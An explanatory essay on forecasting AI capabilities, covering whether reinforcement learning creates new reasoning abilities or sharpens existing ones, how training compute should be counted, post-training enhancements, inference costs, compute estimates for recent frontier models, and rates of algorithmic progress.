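If reinforcement learning mostly makes good answers more frequent, a better method of sampling from the base model should achieve much the same. Karan and Du tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) using power sampling, which raises the probability of each whole answer to a power (they used 4) and rescales the results to sum to 1. This makes answers that were already likely much more likely.

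Sharpening the probabilities of whole answers differs from sharpening one token at a time. Suppose one answer starts with A and has a probability of 40%, while three answers start with B and have 20% each. Sharpening each token favours B, which has a total probability of 60%. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers favours A, which gets 0.16, while B gets 3 × 0.04 = 0.12. A sampler that sharpens whole answers is therefore less likely to choose an opening that is probable overall but leads to no single likely answer.

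Exact power sampling is impractical because it requires computing a probability for every possible answer. Karan and Du's algorithm approximates it by writing an answer in blocks, repeatedly rewriting it from a random point, and keeping or rejecting each rewrite based on its probability under the base model. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 74.8% with power sampling and 78.5% after reinforcement learning. On a programming benchmark, power sampling scored 57.3%, compared with 53.7% after reinforcement learning. Power sampling generated about 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, so the gain came from inference compute.

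But simple token-by-token sharpening had already achieved most of the improvement on MATH500, reaching 69.0%. Power sampling also beat reinforcement learning on programming with another model, Phi-3.5-mini, but this is weak evidence for power sampling because reinforcement learning on mathematics had lowered that model's programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

Later results are mixed. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) cuts the waiting time more than tenfold while keeping the gains. On harder problems, though, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found little benefit. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 10.0% on 90 older AIME problems with power sampling and 11.1% by always taking the most likely token. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) trained a model to match the power distribution directly and got noisy gains that depended on the model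 and the task. They conclude that the method works by picking out likely answers, and that matching the distribution exactly has little value. Such training worked better in *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), where it captured 11.6 of the 12.4 points that sampling 16 candidates had added. These results suggest that base models have a good deal of unused ability on problems of moderate difficulty, but they don't show that everything reinforcement learning adds was already present in the base model.

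### Evidence that reinforcement learning adds something

Several teams have found trained models that stay ahead of their base models even when the base model gets many attempts. *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that prolonged reinforcement learning lets a model solve some problems that its base model failed despite extensive sampling. *h1* (2025) reports the same for problems built by chaining simpler ones. A model trained on gradually longer chains did significantly better than its starting model even at 128 attempts, while training on only the short problems gave no such advantage. In *KARL* (2026), the best of two attempts by a trained agent beat the best of sixteen by its base model. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the base model would stay behind, since Yue and colleagues often saw base models overtake trained ones only after tens or hundreds of attempts.

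The most detailed evidence comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026). The researchers trained a small transformer from scratch on an artificial language with known rewriting rules, such as "replace *ae* with *c*". The model had to reduce a long string to a single symbol within 256 tokens. On harder problems the step-by-step solution didn't fit, so the model had to find shortcuts that combined several rules into one. On the two hardest levels, with 16 problems each, the base model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at those levels in 16 attempts. Since the researchers knew every rule, they could check that the shortcuts were valid.

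A repeat of the test used Qwen3-4B, a pre-trained language model, to simplify logic circuits. After initial fine-tuning on single steps, the model rarely solved the over-length problems even in 1,024 attempts. Reinforcement learning then let it solve 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts at each problem. It also used a shortcut that training had never required, and applied it correctly in seven of nine cases.

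The token limit makes this result look stronger than it is. Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen model solved 39 of 40 problems when the step-by-step solution fit within the limit. It clearly could not solve the others briefly, but with a longer limit it might have solved many of them step by step.

Zhai and colleagues found a smaller gain in their search experiment. Reinforcement learning on the same 200 questions raised the number of two-search problems solved from 77 to 81, with five gained and one lost. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 22% of the time. On mathematics, which the training didn't cover, the model gained three problems and lost three, which gives some idea of the noise. Their comparison with fine-tuning on demonstrations is more convincing, because the model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine problems that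 the fine-tuned model missed and missed only one that the fine-tuned model solved.

### Why both camps can be right

The usual algorithm in these experiments is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model makes a group of attempts at a problem, a program marks each one 1 or 0, and each attempt gets a score:

advantage = (mark − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If every attempt at a problem fails, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This kind of reinforcement learning therefore requires a model that already succeeds at least occasionally.

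Qu's experiment shows how much reinforcement learning depends on those first successes. Three small models learned both string operations perfectly but never saw them combined. None solved any of 150 combined test problems in 64 attempts each. Reinforcement learning did not help two of them but raised the third, Gemma-3-1B, to 47.6% at the first attempt. Gemma improved because, according to the logs, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before training. For one of the two models that had failed, 100 worked examples of combinations raised its first-attempt score to 6.4%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 45.2%.

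Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, did something similar with ordinary mathematics problems. Over three rounds, they identified problems at the limit of a model's ability, had a stronger model write worked solutions for about 20 of them, fine-tuned the original model on those solutions, and continued with reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

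New abilities are also harder to distinguish from more reliable ones than the dispute suggests. If a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each right half the time, it solves the problem about once in 1,000 attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds 35% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses this kind of argument to defend the "new abilities" side, claiming that training on solvable sub-tasks builds chains of reasoning that the base model lacked. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning can help create capabilities, but attributes this to the search, interaction or new information that comes with it.

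The evidence fits Qu's reading best. If a model already produces whole solutions occasionally, reinforcement learning makes them frequent and adds little else. If it has the component skills but almost never combines them, reinforcement learning can train it to do so, provided there are a few successes to start from. If it lacks one of the skills, it usually needs other training first.

Whether a forecast comes true therefore depends on how it words the baseline. If the baseline is "the pre-trained model as it stands", reinforcement learning can count as a new method that adds a capability for little extra compute. If it is "the pre-trained model with any further training", success after reinforcement learning shows that the baseline could already do the task.

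### How many attempts are reasonable

With unrestricted sampling, a language model gives every token a nonzero probability, so it could produce any answer. Even choosing at random from 100,000 tokens would produce a particular 100-token solution after about 10⁵⁰⁰ attempts. A test with k that large is useless because it can't rule out any answer.

Lucky guesses can make a test unreliable when the model gets many attempts at each problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a 6% chance of getting a given problem right within 64 attempts, 23% within 256 and 64% within 1,024. Yue and colleagues removed the 12 AIME problems that the model could sometimes get right without reasoning, and found a similar pattern on the other 18. Programming tasks with thorough tests are less vulnerable to guessing, since random text almost never passes the tests.

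If k is too small, a capability that training could have produced can look absent. When n attempts all fail, the true success rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. For 1,024 attempts that bound is about 0.3%, and a success rate close to it may be plenty for reinforcement learning.

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how rare a successful behavior can be before reinforcement learning fails to teach it. They trained small models on a puzzle game where the usual tool sometimes stops working and the player has to switch to another. A run had about a 50% chance of learning to switch when the researchers expected 35 groups of attempts to contain a successful switch. The chance was 10% with 10 such groups and 90% with 80. With four to eight times the normal budget, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned on the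 normal budget.

The standard training run made 102,400 attempts. When successes are rare, each falls in a different group, so even odds of learning the ability correspond to about one success in 2,900 attempts. The threshold changed with the training recipe and may differ for language models, but the result suggests treating an ability as out of practical reach if it appears too rarely for a model to learn it in a normal reinforcement learning run.

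A sensible standard is about 1,000 attempts per problem, near the upper end of what Yue and colleagues used, and about 100,000 across all problems. The total matters because Gemma, which had no success in 9,600 attempts on test problems, succeeded about once in 20,000 attempts on training problems, and that was enough. For a model with 100 billion weights that writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, 100,000 attempts take about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a tiny fraction of the compute used in a large training run. The tester should fix k, the number of attempts per problem, in advance and choose tasks where k times the chance of passing by luck is well below 1.

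### The card games

In the running example, a model must keep 90% of its improvement at ten card games after losing its notes. The fixed-weight baseline cannot do this because its weights don't change, which supports "could not" in the strong sense without any experiment. The tests matter if the forecaster accepts the sceptic's objection and uses Cortex, which changes a model's weights, as the baseline.

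The plateau test would involve running Cortex on ten games in a row at several sizes and fitting the same kind of curve to the share of improvement it loses. Suppose that runs of 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP lose 60%, 40% and 30%. The fitted floor is then 20%, twice the 10% the forecast allows, so Cortex would never pass. If the largest run loses 28% instead, the floor drops to 10%, exactly at the pass mark. The claim that no amount of compute would be enough therefore depends on a difference of two percentage points in one run. A plateau like this would support only the weaker claim that Cortex can't pass with the compute allowed, because at the forecast's ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP the two curves predict losses of 22.5% and 16.5%, both too high.

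The elicitation test would train the Cortex system on many other card games, rewarding it for what it retains, and then give it the ten new ones. A pass would refute the claim that the system could not have been trained to do this. A failure would support only the narrower claim that this training didn't produce the capability. Failure would be stronger evidence that the system couldn't learn it if several teams had tried different methods, and weaker evidence if the system had almost never retained anything during training, because there would have been little to reward.

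Each attempt in the sampling test consists of practice, deletion and fresh play. At 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP of weight changes per attempt, 1,000 attempts would use twice as much compute as training GPT-3, so 100,000 would be impractical. Systems could also pass by chance. If practice raised scores by 20 points, the system must keep 18 of them to pass. With a measurement error of 9 points, a system that retained nothing would still pass 2.3% of the time, or about 23 times in 1,000, so testers would have to check every apparent success with more play. If none held up, that would support only the weakest claim, that Cortex in its current form almost never retains enough of its gains to pass.

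## What counts as no additional training compute

Every test of an earlier model depends on how much compute the old and new systems may use, and "no additional training compute" has at least three readings. It could mean that developers may not change an existing model's weights, that they may train a new model with no more compute than the old one used, or that they may use as much compute as the largest previous training run by anyone.

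The same model can pass on one reading and fail on another. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI presumes that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and assumes that the extra training took between 1% and 30% of GPT-4o's compute. For GPT-4o itself, Epoch AI estimates 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so o1 would have taken between 3.84 and 4.94 × 10²⁵ in total. With GPT-4o as the baseline, the outcomes are:

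- Same weights: o1 doesn't count, because reinforcement learning changed them.
- Same budget: o1 doesn't count, though it may have gone over by only 1%.
- Largest earlier run: o1 counts, because Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra had already taken about 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

"Same weights" suits questions about what people could still get out of models that are already public. "Same budget" is the best test of a new method, provided the forecast allows a small tolerance so that a 1% overrun doesn't determine the outcome. "Largest earlier run" is the loosest standard. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in early 2025, so a company whose previous model took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP could use more than ten times as much compute on its next one and stay within the limit.

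### The compute ledger

Even with a limit in FLOP, a forecaster has to decide which computation counts towards it. The table gives invented but plausible figures for one model with 100 billion weights, assuming six operations per weight for each training token and two for each token a model writes.

| Item | Amount of work | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Main training | 10 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| Reinforcement learning | 500 billion tokens of attempts, written and then trained on | 4 × 10²³ |
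| Fine-tuning | 1 billion tokens | 6 × 10²⁰ |
| Writing synthetic data | a teacher with 1 trillion weights writes 1 trillion tokens | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| Training that teacher | 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Failed and experimental runs | twice the main training | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Learning during use | 1 million users, 10 million tokens each | 6 × 10²⁴ |

Suppose the ceiling is 10²⁵ FLOP. Main training, reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and synthetic data total 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the model is under the ceiling. Adding either the experiments or the learning during use would put the total over the ceiling, and adding the teacher's training would bring it to more than ten times the ceiling.

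Main training compute has to include the compute used to train any existing model the developer started from. Otherwise, a developer could train a finished model further and report only the compute it added. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents its database of AI models, follows this rule. However, the database records fine-tuning compute in a separate column, so a forecast that relied on the main figure would leave it out. The database also doesn't adjust for numerical precision, so an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 32-bit one.

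Reinforcement learning includes generating the model's attempts during training. The computation is inference, but it counts as training because its purpose is to set the weights. It makes up a quarter of the reinforcement learning total in the table, and the share would be higher if the developer discarded many attempts. Forecasters used to be able to ignore this item. Until about September 2024, most language models used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The essay cites an estimate that developers could then scale up post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute would grow from 1% to 100% of pre-training compute in eight months.

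Distillation is harder to account for. Orca, a model with 13 billion weights, learned from explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training Orca took about 8 × 10²² FLOP and training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, nearly 250 times as much. Counting all of GPT-4's training compute toward Orca's total seems excessive, because GPT-4 had many other uses. Ignoring it would let a developer create a capability in a huge model, copy it into a small one and present the copy as a gain from better methods. A simple fix is to disqualify any system that learned from the outputs of a model trained above the ceiling. Companies sometimes disclose the information needed to apply this rule. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

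Failed and experimental runs may be the largest item. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference, and concludes that most of the company's compute that year went to experiments rather than to final training runs or inference. It makes sense to leave experiments out when comparing two methods, because the old method needed them too and one experiment often informs several models. They have to be included in the debate over a software intelligence explosion, because the question there is how far AI research can go on a fixed stock of chips.

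Learning during use raises the question of whether to count one copy of the model or all of them. In the card-game example, practising on a billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, far below the 10²⁶ ceiling. But if the developer had a million copies each do this and merged what they learned into one set of weights, the total would be 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, six times the ceiling. The sensible rule is to count the compute for all the learning that went into the weights of the copy being tested.

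### What developers can add to a finished model

Davidson and colleagues' 2023 review, the source of the compute-equivalent gain, was an early attempt to measure how much a model can improve after its main training. It sorted post-training enhancements into five overlapping kinds:

- Tools: teaching the model to use a calculator, a search engine or a web browser.
- Prompting: changing the text the model receives, for example by adding solved examples.
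- Scaffolding: writing programs that break up a task and pass information between copies of the model.
- Solution choice: generating many answers and picking one.
- Data: fine-tuning on better examples, including some that models write themselves.

The researchers searched published papers for their data and ran no experiments of their own. They looked for cases like Toolformer's, where a small model with an enhancement beat a larger one without it. The ratio of the two models' training compute gave a lower bound on the gain. For example, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion weights wrote 100 solutions to each school math problem, and a second model, the verifier, picked the most promising one. This beat the version with 175 billion weights, which had taken about 26 times as much training compute, so the gain was more than 26.

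Where no such pair existed, they sometimes estimated the equivalent compute by interpolation. Training a verifier on human marks for each step of a solution, instead of only on whether the final answer was right, raised a mathematics score by about 8 points. A model with 200 times as much pre-training compute had scored 20 points higher than the same baseline. If scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, an 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

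These are some of their results:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (tools) | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one language benchmark, less on others | none | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain of thought (prompting) | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
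| LATS, an agent that searches a tree of possible actions (scaffolding) | over 10 on a programming benchmark | none | about 80 times |
| Verifier choosing from 100 solutions | over 26 on school mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Verifier trained on marks for each step | about 8 on mathematics | 0.001% | same as an ordinary verifier |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers (data) | about 5 on science, over 67 on mathematics | 10% | unchanged |
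| Orca (data) | about 10 on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | unchanged |

In "AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining", most of the gains that could be estimated were equivalent to increasing training compute more than 5 times, and many to increasing it more than 20 times. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. These figures exclude human work. For one technique, people labeled 800,000 reasoning steps, which would take more than 1,100 hours at five seconds per step.

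Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in the individual figures. The large PaLM model in the chain-of-thought comparison had trained on too little text for its size, which made it easier to beat and inflated the gain. When they repeated the estimate with newer models, the gains were much smaller. Extrapolation also produced an absurd gain of 1.2 million for fine-tuning on scientific papers and then taking a majority vote among many answers, which they attributed to a poor model of how scores grow with compute. They also suspected that researchers tend to publish comparisons that flatter their own techniques, and that the gains from several enhancements do not simply multiply.

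A more important limit for forecasts of new capabilities is that a large gain can mean either that the enhancement is very good or only that extra training compute does little for that benchmark. For agents, the figure is often meaningless. One system in the review connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment and synthesised several chemicals. A bare language model of any size cannot do that, but only because it isn't connected to the equipment. Showing that a method adds a capability requires a baseline with the same tools as the new system.

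Later evidence supports the general finding that finished models can still improve. PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a Korean summary of an annual report by the investor Nathan Benaich, describes a test of GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Changing the model's tools, context and feedback raised its score from 52.5% to 65.5% without changing its weights. The gain is useful but isn't evidence of a new capability, since the model could already solve half the tasks.

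Researchers still lack good data on how such gains change with the size of the training run. Davidson and colleagues measured each gain at a single size and declined to extrapolate. In a later essay, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) asks AI companies to publish the data. In his made-up example, a design saves 10% of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. Forecasters therefore need to specify the training run size at which they compare methods.

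### Paying for a capability at inference

The table also shows that developers can avoid training costs by spending more on each answer. The verifier raised inference costs 200-fold and LATS about 80-fold. Karan and Du's power sampling also avoids training costs by raising inference costs.

AlphaCode, a programming system from 2022, illustrates roughly how much inference compute can substitute for training compute. According to Davidson and colleagues, a version with 300 million weights that wrote a million candidate programs per problem beat a version with 9 billion weights that wrote 1,000. The larger version took about 100 times as much compute to train. The smaller one wrote 1,000 times as many programs, but each took about a thirtieth as much compute, so it used roughly 33 times as much inference compute per problem.

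An answer that takes a hundred times as much compute can still take very little compared with training. If a model with 100 billion weights writes 100,000 tokens per answer instead of 1,000, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP still takes as much arithmetic as 500 million of the longer answers. The compute needed for inference will rarely prevent some system from doing a task once, but it may determine whether a company can offer the capability to millions of people, so its importance depends on which of these is being forecast.

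Reasoning models combine a modest amount of extra training with much longer answers. Epoch AI's essay on GPT-5 estimates that the new training techniques let developers cut pre-training compute about tenfold and reach the same performance, though it describes the figure as rough and dependent on the benchmark. Part of that reduction is compute moved from training to inference, because longer answers take more compute to generate. Someone who compares only training compute will attribute the whole reduction to better training methods.

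Inference is also getting cheaper. According to PyTorchKR's summary, the cost of reaching a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. If that continued, an answer that costs 100 times too much today would be affordable in a little over seven quarters. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents was growing 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity was growing 2.6-fold. A forecast with no limit on inference therefore becomes easier to fulfil every year, even without any new method. A limit in dollars has the same problem, so a limit in FLOP or tokens per task is better.

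### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Before GPT-5, each whole-number generation of GPT had used around 100 times as much training compute as the one before. At that pace, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training, according to Transformer. But Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier in 2025.

Epoch AI gives a hypothetical example in which GPT-4.5 cost $200 million in pre-training and $2 million in post-training. With the new reasoning techniques, a model with only $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training could match its overall performance, cutting the total cost from $202 million to $22 million. OpenAI could then increase post-training on the smaller model until it beat GPT-4.5 on tasks such as coding and search, and still spend less in total. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't scale up post-training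 on a model as large as GPT-4.5 because it lacked the time, the training data and the compute for experiments, and faced competitive pressure to release a model.

If GPT-4.5 is the baseline and only the final training run counts, GPT-5 used no additional training compute. It fails the "same weights" reading because it was a different model. It probably also fails if experiments count, since Epoch AI put OpenAI's spending on research and training compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. If a larger model wrote some of GPT-5's training data, which Epoch AI raises as a general possibility for small models, the answer also depends on whether the forecast counts the larger model's compute. None of this shows that GPT-5 had a new capability in the strong sense, because Epoch AI describes a way to use less compute to reach performance that more pre-training could also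 have reached.

Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 in 2026, but the public evidence about its training is poor. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布*, repeated a social media claim that the model has about 10 trillion weights. Even if that is true, the training compute remains uncertain, because many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. The run would have taken 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP if GPT-6 used 5% of its weights per token and trained on 50 trillion tokens, or 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP if it used 10% and trained on 100 trillion.

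### What outsiders can find out

When a developer publishes the number of weights and training tokens, anyone can estimate the compute by multiplication. When it doesn't, outsiders can multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chip's top speed and the share of that speed the run achieved, typically 30 to 50%. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI gives ranges of 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and 90 to 165 days. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the estimate runs from 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using the low end of every range, to 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, using the high ends.

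Another method estimates training compute from benchmark scores. Epoch AI fits a curve of score against compute for models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the score of a model whose compute is undisclosed. For GPT-4.5 this gave 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below the entire range estimated from hardware. A forecast with a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP could therefore resolve differently depending on which of Epoch AI's estimates a judge used.

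In Epoch AI's tests on models with known training compute, estimates based on benchmark scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-v2 was 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the model actually took 1.0 × 10²⁴. These estimates have a more basic flaw when used to forecast the effect of better methods. If a new method lets a run of 10²⁵ FLOP match the scores of an older run of 10²⁶, the estimate for the new run will be 10²⁶, and the forecaster will wrongly attribute the improvement to more compute. Epoch AI tells users to leave benchmark-based estimates out of any study of how benchmarks relate to compute. It doesn't apply this approach to reasoning models such as o1 and o3, and gives no figure for them.

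There is little evidence of how much compute was used to train the leading models of 2026. None of the ten newest entries in *Data Insights*, which run from September to early December, estimates the compute of a single frontier training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of the total computing capacity of five large developers, but total capacity is a poor guide to the compute used in one run. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent just under $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% of top speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million, or 1.4% of that spending.

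The best recent evidence comes from Anthropic. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company as stating in December that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and often considerably less, including reinforcement learning. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement covers "most" of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. The statement is still surprising given older outside estimates from Epoch AI, which had put Claude Opus 4, from 2025, at a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and extrapolated that about 30 notable models would be above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027.

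Forecasters can quantify this uncertainty. Epoch AI labels its estimates "confident", "likely" or "speculative", meaning that it is 90% sure the true figure is within a factor of 3, 10 or 31 of the estimate, respectively. Suppose its best estimate for a model is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half of a 10²⁶ ceiling. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the model exceeded the ceiling is about 15% for a confident estimate, 31% for a likely one and 37% for a speculative one.

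The companies could remove most of this doubt. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, argues that the companies already know how much compute each model took and could publish it immediately. An upper bound like Anthropic's would be enough to settle a forecast, as long as the company named the model and listed which items of the ledger the bound covered.

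## How much methods improve when compute is held fixed

Knowing a model's exact training compute doesn't show how quickly better methods will raise what that much compute can achieve. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues made the best-known estimate, using hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months. This means it fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, and by some 22,000 over the whole period. In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho's best guess was a factor of 10 a year, counting post-training as well, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. At a factor of 10 a year, the compute needed for a capability falls a hundredfold in two years. The same fall takes 14 months at a factor of 50 and more than six and a half years at a factor of 2.

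### Estimating the rate from past models

One way to estimate how fast methods improve is to pick a benchmark score, find the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them, and plot their compute against their release dates. The slope of a line fitted to these points gives the rate of progress. Few models have both a known compute figure and a comparable score, so most of these lines are fitted to only a few points, and some give absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a year.

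Another way is to fit one equation to all the models at once. In a simplified version, performance depends on C × g^t, where C is training compute, t is the release date in years and g is the yearly gain from better methods. The fitted g is the value that best explains why later models do better with the same compute. The estimates for pre-training that Ho collected for Epoch AI suggest a several-fold gain each year, but their error bars run from 1.1 to 300.

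Ho's 2024 equation assumed that all developers have equally good methods on any given date. Parker Whitfill objected that they don't, and that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than the paper's estimate. Ho calls this a potentially devastating rebuttal. A reader's comment on Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives an example. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, used about a tenth of the compute of two model families from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, to get the same score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. Comparing these models by date alone would suggest that methods got about ten times worse in two years.

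The line-on-a-graph method is also less useful for forecasting new capabilities, because each line starts with a model that already had the ability and then tracks how little compute later models needed to match it.

### Taking a transformer apart

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which methods had produced the 22,000-fold saving. They began with ablations, which means reverting one component of a model at a time and measuring how much more compute it then needs to reach the same loss. In small transformers they swapped modern choices for older ones:

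- the activation function, a simple formula that each artificial neuron applies to its input
- the way the model encodes word order
- normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing between layers
- the schedule for lowering the learning rate during training
- the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes

Most of the modern choices gained less than a factor of 2, and the learning-rate schedule made almost no difference. The gains also overlapped. The product of the individual gains, including the gain from replacing the pre-transformer architecture, was 21.7, but all the changes together gained only a factor of 7.9.

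Since small models could explain so little of the 22,000, Gundlach and colleagues looked for gains that grow with the size of the run. They compared transformers with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent design that was standard in language modelling before the transformer. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, tuned the learning rate in the same way for both, and fitted a curve to each:

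loss = 1.9 + A·C^(−a)

The transformer's curve was steeper, meaning its exponent, a, was larger than the LSTM's exponent, b. An LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(a/b) to match a transformer trained with compute C, so the compute-equivalent gain grows as C^(a/b − 1). With made-up exponents of a = 0.10 and b = 0.075, the gain grows with the cube root of compute, so using a thousand times as much compute increases the gain tenfold. In the experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Extrapolating the curves to 2017 training budgets gives a gain of about 77.

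Reverting the post-2017 improvements or changing the optimiser barely altered the slope of the transformer's scaling curve, so these methods save roughly the same fraction of compute at every size tested.

The other scale-dependent method that Gundlach and colleagues identified corrected earlier advice on how to divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. In 2022 DeepMind researchers used their Chinchilla model to show that the amount of training text should grow as fast as the model. Given a hundred times the compute, Kaplan's rule makes the model about 29 times larger and the text 3.5 times longer, whereas the Chinchilla rule makes each about 10 times larger. The two rules do about equally well at 10²⁰ FLOP. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the typical budget of a notable model in 2023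 on the trend that Gundlach and colleagues use, the Chinchilla rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. They calculated this from published formulas and assumed that developers had followed Kaplan's rule before the Chinchilla rule appeared, which is unclear for many models.

### The same methods at two budgets

The revised version of the paper puts the total gain at 3,360 times by 2023. On a log scale, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of it. The first version gave 6,930 times for 2023 and 21,400 times for 2025. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, compares the 2025 figure with a gain of only about 155 times for someone who had kept training at 10¹⁸ FLOP throughout.

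| Source of the gain | 2023 budgets, revised version | 2025 budgets, first version | Fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 846 | about 60 |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | almost 10 | about 1 |
| Everything else | 2.6 | about 2.6 | about 2.6 |
| Total | 3,360 | 21,400 | 155 |

The 60 is what remains of 155 after dividing by 2.6, because at that size Kaplan's rule costs almost nothing.

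The doubling time is the number of months divided by the base-2 logarithm of the gain. Over the 96 months from 2017 to 2025, a 21,400-fold gain is 14.4 doublings, or one every 6.7 months. The 155-fold gain measured with compute held fixed is 7.3 doublings, or one every 13 months, which is about half the pace.

Even a doubling time of 13 months makes progress look steadier than it was, because most of the gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP came from the transformer alone. The remaining factor of 2.6 corresponds to a doubling time of almost six years. The estimates also depend on the starting date. Researchers could have built the LSTM baseline in 2012, and counting from then gives doubling times of about 11 and 21 months.

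The figure of 155 is uncertain. The first version of the paper mentions only a 20-fold gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP, which would mean a doubling every 22 months. But that is hard to reconcile with its estimate of a 91-fold gain from the transformer alone at 2017 budgets, which were only about twice 10¹⁸ FLOP on the paper's own trend.

All the large totals depend on extrapolation. The LSTM runs stopped at around 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the 2025 figure relies on extending their curve to about a million times that compute. With the made-up exponents above, the gain grows a hundredfold over that range, but it would grow only 32-fold if the LSTM's exponent were 0.080 instead of 0.075. Gundlach and colleagues accordingly give a wide sensitivity range for their total, from 485 to 35,860. They also found little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

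The fitted curves can't reveal a capability that was new in the strong sense, because they share a floor of 1.9, which makes every gain finite. Separate fits in the first version gave floors close to 1.9 for both designs, which provides some support for a common floor, but those fits also relied on small runs.

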